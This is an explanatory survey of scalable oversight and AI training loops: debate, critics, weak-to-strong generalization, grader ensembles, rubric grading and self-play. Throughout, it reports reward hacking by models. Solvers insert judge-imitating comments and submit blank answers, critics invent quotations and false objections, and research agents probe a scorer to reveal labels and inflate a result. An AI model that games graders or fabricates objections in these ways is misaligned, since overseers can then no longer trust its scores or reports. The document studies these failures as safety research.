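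In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) remove the need to guess by making Alice write out her reasoning in full. Bob works through the same steps and points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They prove that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the reasoning is. For example, a person training a model to write contracts would have to read only a few sentences of each one.

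The condition is that the model can write out reasoning that a person with unlimited patience could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible, because a calculation that is short for a model can become far too long to write out when every step has to make sense to a person. Recursive debate, like halving the list, avoids writing everything out, but it is vulnerable to obfuscation.

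### Betting on which part is wrong

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but changes Bob's job. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob now estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to say which is false. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until the judge can settle what is left.

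Suppose Alice has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gains

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Alice can no longer gain by obfuscating, because she would have to know something that Bob doesn't. The main theorem is that Bob can always find probabilities good enough to keep a dishonest Alice from gaining much, using not too much more computation than she does.

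An honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in its parts. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study leaves at most a 4% chance that the claim is wrong. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion wrong every time, because a different step could fail each time. Alice can lose with such an argument even if it is correct, because the judge couldn't distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

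An early version of the work defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. A revision from July 2026 corrects the error, but the guarantee is still weak for deep arguments. An honest Alice's average reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, this is about one four-millionth of the largest reward available in a single round, a very faint signal to train on. Bob's work also grows by a factor of 2³ for each extra subclaim at a level. That factor comes to 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

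In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose a method without a second debater. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. In their method, one model carries out a long calculation that relies on many human judgments, then proves to the judge that it did so correctly. If the result would survive errors in 5% of those judgments, the judge has to spot-check on the order of 20 of them. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the judge has to check them all. Debate's critics and defenders have therefore arrived at much the same condition, that the conclusion must not depend on any single step.

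### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, and with random pixels it identified 59.4% of the digits. Two debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose between two digits instead of ten. When any wrong choice among the ten counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

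In later experiments with language, critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), though the models sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise.

Results for full debates were mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate often helped judges answer questions about a passage they couldn't see, but helped less when they could see it. When judges couldn't see the passage, the debaters may have helped mainly by quoting it. A judge grading a research plan, by contrast, usually has the whole plan and needs help understanding it.

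### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case with programming problems and with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles about coloured grids. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the judge heard only from the solver. The gains are in points of macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones:

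| Solver and critic | Judge | Tasks | Share the judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic was added, treating the critic's objections as opinions to summarise. With only five pairs, this explanation is only a reasonable hypothesis. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

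Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones it rejected stayed about the same. A drop like this matters in training. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers, and a critic cuts the share of wrong answers it accepts from 30% to 20%. Each round of filtering would then multiply the odds of a right answer by 4.5 instead of 3.

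### Debate as a training reward

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may still fail once a solver trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a smaller model than the solver and was not updated during training. It gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in the solver's favour.

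In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong before the judge voted. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. One model played both roles and trained on both rewards. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

A solver trained with the judge alone peaked at 72.6% accuracy on unseen problems and then got worse, while one trained with the critic as well peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. A solver trained on correct answers reached 77.3%. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems, so both solvers trained on its verdicts did better than it did.

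The difference in the peaks is small, and the difference afterwards matters more. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and coincided with high rewards for wrong answers. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. On tasks without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop such a run, so a reward that stays reliable through long training is more useful than two points of accuracy.

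Debate needed the right setup to do this. In early trials the critic wrote very long arguments and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Using a critic that hadn't trained alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. The critic then won by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge and a critic. But the replies were full of capital letters and accusations, so the improvement didn't come from the debate becoming more civil.

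Another test used the correct answers to train a critic to persuade the judge of the truth. The critic learned this slowly, although the same model easily learned to recognise which solutions were right. A critic can therefore recognise a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge.

A 2026 study by Wells and colleagues was less successful at preventing reward hacking. Its solver became more accurate, but its critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that this solver had nearly mastered its problems before training, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which result is more typical.

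### Testing against people who know the answer

To test an oversight method, researchers need to know whether the judge was right. A design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed in 2022, places a model between non-experts and experts. The non-experts work with the model on questions they couldn't answer well alone, and the experts then provide the correct answers. If the non-experts come close to the experts' accuracy, the method has helped them judge beyond their own knowledge.

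For instance, people without medical training could use a debate between models to assess trial plans, and specialists could then grade their verdicts. Kenton and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with a small model as the non-expert judge and an answer key to grade its verdicts.

The design stops working when no specialist can say whether a plan is sound, because nobody can then score the judge's verdict. Success on easier plans is only indirect evidence that the judge will be right about harder ones, which may contain different kinds of flaws, and a stronger model may be better at hiding them. Some forecasts can eventually be scored against what happens, but possibly years too late to be useful in training.

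According to Elasky and colleagues, another study, by Engels and colleagues in 2025, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model grows. It used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding flaws in code, and a war game. Engels and colleagues measured the gap in Elo points, which rate chess players by their results, and calculated how often oversight would succeed in a chain of models, each overseeing a stronger one. At the same gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen model became stronger.

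A chain also has to hold at every link. Smaller gaps would make each link safer, but the chain would need more of them.

### Which tasks a helped judge would let in

When a model sets its own tasks, a filter that uses a direct grader has to discard any task whose answers the grader can't assess as a whole. Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need a model's help once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. With a model as critic, the filter could keep a task if bad answers usually contain a specific flaw that the critic can find and the judge can confirm.

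Many trial plans would qualify, since they tend to fail for identifiable reasons, such as too few patients or no comparison group. A large change to a program would qualify too, because the critic can name an input that breaks it. A literature review whose conclusion rests on dozens of studies would also qualify, since the conclusion could still hold despite a mistake about one of them.

Debate would often not let a judge check a long chain of reasoning in which every step is essential, or a judgment that rests more on experience than on argument. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be confident about many more things than they could prove step by step to a layperson. For example, a model that has read every published trial might correctly predict that a plan will fail but have no particular flaw to show the judge.

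A further difficulty in a closed loop is that the same model would be both critic and judge. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a critic that was no better than the judge didn't help. Because the two roles share weights, the critic's advantage would have to come from something else, such as more time to think or a narrower task. Some advantage is plausible, since looking for one flaw in a plan is narrower than assessing all of it, but any blind spot in the model would affect both roles.

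The usual reward for the proposer could also encourage it to write tasks that confuse a debate judge. A task on which the judge is easily swayed would produce mixed verdicts and so look moderately difficult, which could earn the proposer a high reward. R-Zero's filter similarly kept ambiguous questions because they split the solver's answers. The debate experiments above would not have revealed this problem, because their tasks all came from people, programs or existing datasets.

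One possible safeguard is for the proposer to take a plan that the judge accepts, plant a serious flaw in it, and submit both versions to debate. Zhou and colleagues' proposer similarly had to supply wrong solutions with each checking program. The filter would keep a task only if the judge accepted the original plan and rejected the flawed one. This would remove tasks on which the judge can't recognise even a planted flaw, but it would test only the kinds of flaw that the proposer knows how to plant.

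## Training a strong model on the grades of weaker ones

Debate is meant to improve a weak judge's verdicts before a solver trains on them. But a solver can also outperform the judge whose verdicts it trained on, as Kenton and colleagues' solvers did. This can happen when the solver is already capable enough at a task to learn what the verdicts were meant to reward without learning the judge's mistakes. If training goes on too long, the solver usually learns the mistakes too.

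### Learning the rule without the errors

Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 70% right, and a larger model trains on its labels. If the small model's mistakes are random, no simple rule reproduces them. The easiest pattern for the larger model to learn is whether the reviewer liked the film, so it may label nearly every new review correctly. But if the small model labels every sarcastic review by its literal meaning, the larger model may learn that pattern too and label "A triumph, if you enjoy watching paint dry" positive.

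Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models to stand in for the people. Weak-to-strong training, as they set it up, has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
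3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every test, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when the two models were close in size. On predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. This is the most worrying result for training loops, because developers use such predictions to grade open-ended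 work.

Burns and colleagues think that the large model already learned the task in pretraining, and that the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do. Larger students did copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students, even though training rewarded copying. The researchers then also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer contradicted the label. On the language tasks, this raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the largest student.

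Training the students for too long undid some of the benefit. On the language tasks, stopping each student when its true accuracy peaked would have raised the recovery by 15 percentage points. A student with unlimited data would eventually copy its supervisor exactly, much as models in Yi and colleagues' theory converge to their grader's estimate.

The experiment is also easier for the student than a real attempt to exceed human ability would be, because the pretraining data included many examples of people doing such tasks well. The ceiling is the large model's performance after training on correct labels, so even a PGR of 1 mainly shows that weak labels can bring out ability the model already has.

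### Later attempts

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, but it also warns against training for too long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that if the weak labels and the student's earlier training data are both biased, mixing them generally doesn't lead to the truth, however much data there is.

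*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended the effect to interactive tasks, where strong models trained on a weak model's attempts consistently did better than the weak model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids weak labels, because imitating them tends to hold a student near its teacher's level. Instead, it compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning and uses the difference as a reward for a stronger student. This improved students that were already better than the small model.

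Weak grades don't help every model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models whose training scores levelled off quickly had memorised answers that their written reasoning did not support. Training on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning fixed this, but more reinforcement learning was unlikely to.

The largest reported improvement came from automated research at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion weights to supervise one with four billion, on a task like the preference task above. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%.

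One of the agents' methods uses both models' confidence to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, and combines this estimate with the strong model's own prediction. It recovered 78% of the gap. But when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance.

The agents also exploited the scoring system. They could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked, so some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others kept whichever random starting point scored best. The 97% figure is therefore probably too high. Wen and colleagues got better evidence by testing two of the methods on new datasets. The best method worked on both mathematics and code, while the other worked only on mathematics.

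### Combining several weak graders

If five graders are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 70% of the time.

Model graders are much closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

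$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\phi}$$

where n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. For these nine, it comes to 2.18. Adding more judges like them would hardly help, since even a hundred would be worth only about 2.5 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Giving better graders more weight can help, but it requires knowing which graders are better. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a method that estimates each grader's accuracy mostly from how often the graders agree with one another.

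Suppose grader A agrees with B on 74% of answers and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 62%. Assume that their errors are independent, that each grader is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and that all three do better than chance. Then A must be 90% accurate, B 80% and C 70%. For example, A and B agree 74% of the time because both are right on 72% of answers (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 2% (0.1 × 0.2). A vote from A should multiply the odds that an answer is right by 9, and a vote from C by about 2.3, so A would outvote two graders like C.

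Weaver handles graders with different accuracies on right and wrong answers, and drops the least reliable ones. It also uses correct labels for 1% of the questions, partly to estimate what share of answers are right. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times and used 33 models to grade the answers. These are the average accuracies on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions:

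| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect grader | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four-fifths of the gap between taking the first answer and having a perfect grader. A plain average of ten graders closed almost none of it, so the weighting and choice of graders matter a great deal. The graders were unreliable, but some were as large as the solver.

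Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra grader helped less than the one before, because the graders shared biases on hard questions. They used Weaver only to choose among finished answers, though they suggest using it in training too. A solver trained on its scores could learn to produce the mistakes that most of the graders miss. They also trained a model with 400 million weights to predict Weaver's scores. This model needs much less compute and kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

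### Training the grader alongside the solver

A fixed grader falls behind as its solver improves. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the grader and solver in turn on proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, which a proof checker like Lean can't check.

The grader was first trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). For each proof, it listed the problems it found and gave a score, and it earned more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'. It could therefore be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if it had invented the problems it listed.

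To close it, the researchers trained a second model on experts' ratings of earlier criticisms. This model rated whether the problems the grader raised were real and whether they justified the score, and its rating became part of the grader's reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. But the second model also measured that quality, so some of the rise may only show that the grader learned to write criticisms that this model rates highly.

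The solver had to grade itself too. After each proof it wrote an assessment in the grader's format, and its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

R_proof is the grader's score for the proof. R_assessment is high if the solver gives its proof the same score as the grader does and describes real problems. A solver that writes a worthless proof can still earn 0.24 by explaining what is wrong with it, but it earns nothing if it gives the same proof a perfect score. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the solver earns more if it finds and fixes its mistakes before finishing.

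As the solver improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to label its proofs. The researchers therefore had the grader read each new proof many times. If a reading reported a problem, the model checked that criticism several times and took a majority vote. A proof got a low score if enough of the readings that gave it that score passed the check, and a score of 1 if no reading found a real problem. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them.

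Extra readings help when the grader can detect a flaw but usually misses it. If one reading finds the flaw 10% of the time, 64 independent readings will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the grader can't detect the flaw, all 64 will miss it, and the proof will enter training with a perfect score.

In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Using a lot of computation for search, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition on which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own grading.

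This is the best evidence so far that a learned grader can keep up with a solver over several rounds, though we can't tell from the competition scores how much the updates to the grader contributed. People also supplied the 17,503 training problems and the first sets of scores.

Prover-verifier games train the grader partly on wrong solutions written to fool it. In a 2024 version, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a "helpful" solver for correct solutions to school mathematics problems that convinced a small grader, and a "sneaky" solver for wrong solutions that convinced it. They then trained the grader on both kinds of solution. Over several rounds, the grader became harder to fool, and people found the helpful solver's solutions easier to check. But the method required known answers to identify the wrong solutions.

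### Grading with a rubric

For open-ended work, a developer can give the grader a rubric for each task, which is a list of weighted criteria. If the task is to advise a parent whose child has a fever, the rubric might give 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for warning against aspirin and 2 for mentioning fluids. If the grader decides that an answer meets only the first and third criteria, the reward is 7/10.

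Each decision is simpler than judging the whole answer, but a solver can still exploit the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. Three leading models from different companies marked the same answers but took no part in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to accept, and counted how many all three outside models rejected:

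| Training grader | Agreement with the outside models | Rejected, medicine | Rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76–83% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of its new decisions to accept a criterion as met were mistakes. About a third of all its mistakes were accepting answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the solver trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the solver trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

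The rubrics had a flaw that a better grader couldn't fix. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to avoiding errors or padding. After the solver was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, the outside models preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of questions when they followed the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained solver's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

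### Why the highest scores mislead

A grader's score combines an answer's real quality with the grader's error. If both vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 points above average, but only half of that lead will be real. The other half comes from selecting an answer that the grader overrated.

A grader's random errors average out over training, but anything it consistently overrates, such as confident openings or long lists, becomes more common in the solver's answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants such biases in a grader. Gupta and Joshi report that solvers discovered six of the eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps. Biases less related to the task took longer to find.

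A solver can also exploit a bias that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics answers. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted blank answers and the solver learned to submit them.

### Refreshed graders, outside graders and true labels

In the same experiment, the researchers retrained the judge on text known to fool it. The average number of wrongly accepted answers during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed did so again. But a new search found other text that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Retraining the judge once fixes the known flaws, but a solver that trains for long enough may find others.

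An outside grader can show when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the solver every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the gap between the two sets of scores grows, the solver is probably exploiting the training judge. A judge that is always a little too generous won't cause a false alarm, because its bias shifts every score equally.

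The stronger judge may have the same weaknesses, though. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which solvers were trained against judges that reason before deciding. The solvers learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They measured how differently the solver wrote with and without the rubric. With the weak grader, this difference stopped shrinking at about the time real quality peaked, while the training score was still rising.

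True labels are the most direct remedy, but a solver may need many of them. In the arithmetic experiment with the altered checker, Gupta and Joshi report that a correct checker every tenth step was enough for milder flaws that had stalled learning. For flaws that caused a collapse, the correct checker had to grade every second step. Even then, the solver kept writing the text that triggered the flaw, so it could have exploited the flaw again if the true labels had stopped.

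### Keeping the grader ahead

Suppose a grader starts by accepting 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and in each round the solver's wrong answers become 10 percentage points more likely to pass. After six rounds, the grader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and further training on its scores makes the solver worse. If retraining the grader reverses 5 points of that increase each round, the two rates become equal after twelve rounds instead. If it reverses all 10, the solver can keep learning.

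So the grader has to improve at least as fast as the solver learns to exploit it. Over a short run, a good fixed grader may be enough, as GPT-OSS-120B was for most rubric criteria. A poor one can fail from the start. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with judges at most 81% accurate made a solver worse, while training with judges at least 92% accurate improved it.

The grader must also keep recognising good work as tasks get harder. In another study, a grader working without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. A solver trained on those grades would often get no credit for the successes that extend its abilities.

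The grader's progress is hard to measure from inside the training loop. Yang and colleagues warn that a solver and a grader can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stalls or falls. If the grader approves more and more of the solver's answers, the solver may be improving, or the grader may be accepting more wrong answers. Finding out which requires testing the grader on the solver's latest answers, using labels that neither model produced.

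## Information from outside the loop

A solver and grader that share blind spots need answers that neither of them produced. These can come from documents, from running something and observing the result, or from a person or a stronger model. Such sources can bring new information about the world into the loop, so the data processing inequality no longer limits the loop. But turning that information into tasks the solver can learn from still takes time or money.

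### Documents that only the proposer can read

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer comes from the passage. The solver answers the question eight times without seeing the passage, and a program compares its answers with the proposer's.

One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which is in the passage. Later, it generated a question about an alien moon that is as wide as ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun. The task was to find the distance to the star. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million km, which is the Earth–Sun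 distance in the passage.

Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 35.8 to 44.9. In the same tests, R-Zero reached 39.5 and *Absolute Zero* reached 40.7.

The passage supplies an answer, but nothing checks that the question leads to it. The proposer's reward can also favour bad questions. If p is the share of the solver's answers that match, the reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

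The proposer's reward is highest when half of the answers match. Some of the questions are multiple choice with four options, so a solver that guesses at random will match about a quarter of the time. The proposer then earns 0.82 out of 1, even if the question makes no sense.

The solver still has to guess a new fact before training can reinforce it, so SPICE probably gives the solver practice in reasoning more than it teaches new facts.

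*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen et al., 2025) adds a check on the question. The proposer starts from an answer, such as a person's name, searches a copy of Wikipedia and writes a question that leads to that answer. The same model then tries to answer the question using the pages the proposer found. If it fails, the filter drops the question. If it succeeds, the solver has to find the answer through its own searches.

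A proposer could exploit this check. Given five biographies, it could generate the question "Which person was born first?", which is easy to answer with those five pages and impossible to answer without them. Lu and colleagues therefore added four unrelated pages to the material used in the check, which makes such a question harder to answer.

The check accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.2% on three sets of general knowledge questions. Training without the check raised this to only 49.5%, while training with the check and the unrelated pages raised it to 60.0%. On questions that require several facts, the score rose from 36.5% to 36.7% without the check and to 41.6% with the check and the unrelated pages. People still influenced what the model practised, because the starting answers came from public training sets.

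Documents are easy to obtain, but using them well takes a lot of computation. For each document, SPICE may need up to 64 answers from the solver just to score the proposer's questions. In Search Self-play, the proposer can search up to ten times to write one question, and the solver then searches again on each attempt. Documents are also limited to what somebody has already written down.

### Environments that respond

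In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), a proposer turns documents into programs that respond to the solver. A simple example is a game in which the solver has six tries to guess a five-letter word, and the program reports after each try which letters are right. The solver can act, observe the result and act again, unlike in EvoEnv, where the proposer also writes programs but the solver gives a single answer.

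The proposer also writes a hint for each game. The solver plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and regret is the difference between the two average scores. An impossible game has low regret because the hint doesn't help, and an easy game has low regret because the solver doesn't need the hint. Regret can therefore separate hard games from impossible ones, which a low pass rate can't do. But it can also reward an unfair game if the hint supplies a rule that the instructions left out.

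Regret makes up 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% depends on how close the solver's win rate without the hint is to one half. This second part lowers the reward for games that the solver always loses without the hint and always wins with it. Those games have very high regret but give no training signal.

SPADE raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, from 50.2 to 58.3 on eight benchmarks. Training the same model on a fixed set of environments designed by people raised the average to 53.0. About four-fifths of SPADE's gain came from four sets of puzzles, while scores on competition mathematics barely changed. The puzzles resemble the training games more than the other benchmarks do, so the average overstates how widely the improvement transferred.

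Giving the proposer documents kept its games varied. By one measure, 100 games written with documents contained the equivalent of 68 distinct games, compared with four for 100 games written without them. At one point, the proposer without documents wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

Each set of games lasted four training steps, so a 400-step run needed about 2,400 games. The solver played each game 64 times without the hint and 16 times with it, for about 192,000 plays.

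These programs show the solver the consequences of rules that the model wrote. A simulated shop can teach a solver to process a return correctly, but it can't show how real customers behave.

An experiment can produce a result that nobody knew beforehand. For example, an agent can change how a model is trained, run the training and measure whether the model improves. The result serves as a grade for the idea even if no person or model could have predicted it.

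Such grades are slow and expensive to get. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes research tasks in which one attempt can use up to 12 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip. A GRPO group of eight attempts could therefore take 96 chip-hours and would give the solver only eight scores to learn from. Results also vary by chance, so a solver may learn to repeat an experiment until it gets a lucky result.

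### Asking for help on 157 tasks

A loop can save money by using outside help only for useful tasks the model can't solve. *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 3B coding model that wrote short programs and predicted their output. Running the programs gave the correct answers, as in *Absolute Zero*.

The proposer also predicted how many of the solver's attempts would succeed, and earned more the closer it was:

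$$R = 1 - |\text{actual pass rate} - \text{predicted pass rate}|$$

When every attempt at a task failed, the loop scored the task on how hard the proposer had predicted it would be and how unfamiliar it was to the solver. The higher these scores were relative to those of recent tasks, the more likely the loop was to call a 32B model for a solution. If the solution was correct, the solver trained on it.

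The loop requested outside solutions for 157 of 12,800 tasks, or 1.2%. The solver's mathematics average rose from 21.0 to 32.3, compared with 28.0 when it trained without help. The average reached only 28.4 with help on randomly chosen tasks, and 27.9 with about twice as many requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that too many outside solutions disrupted the solver's own way of reasoning.

The evidence that the requests helped is weak. More than half of the difference between 28.0 and 32.3 came from one set of 40 competition problems, where the model with help solved five more. On programming, help raised the average by only 0.6 points.

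Asking a 32B model 157 times costs little, but asking people would cost more. If each answer took an expert an hour at $100 an hour, 157 answers would cost $15,700, and help with all 12,800 tasks would cost $1.28 million. Training would also have to pause until each answer arrived or continue without it.

### Improvement or distillation?

Three of these experiments include a comparison without the outside source:

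| Loop | Outside source | Before training | Trained without the source | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Documents | 35.8 | 40.7 | 43.9 |
| SPADE | Documents | 50.2 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| Self-aware RL (Zhang and colleagues) | 32B model | 21.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

The models made 40% to 62% of their gains without the source. Programs still graded the work in the last two, so these figures don't show that a closed loop can achieve half of the improvement. SPADE's figures also come from the best checkpoint in each run. Without documents, the model peaked around step 111 of 400 and then got worse, so the source matters more in longer runs.

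When the outside information comes from a stronger model, some of the gain may be distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a more capable one. The 3B solver did this when it trained on the 32B model's solutions. Choosing which tasks to get help with seems to have mattered too, since help with random tasks added almost nothing. But a developer's strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so this result doesn't show that such a model could improve the same way.

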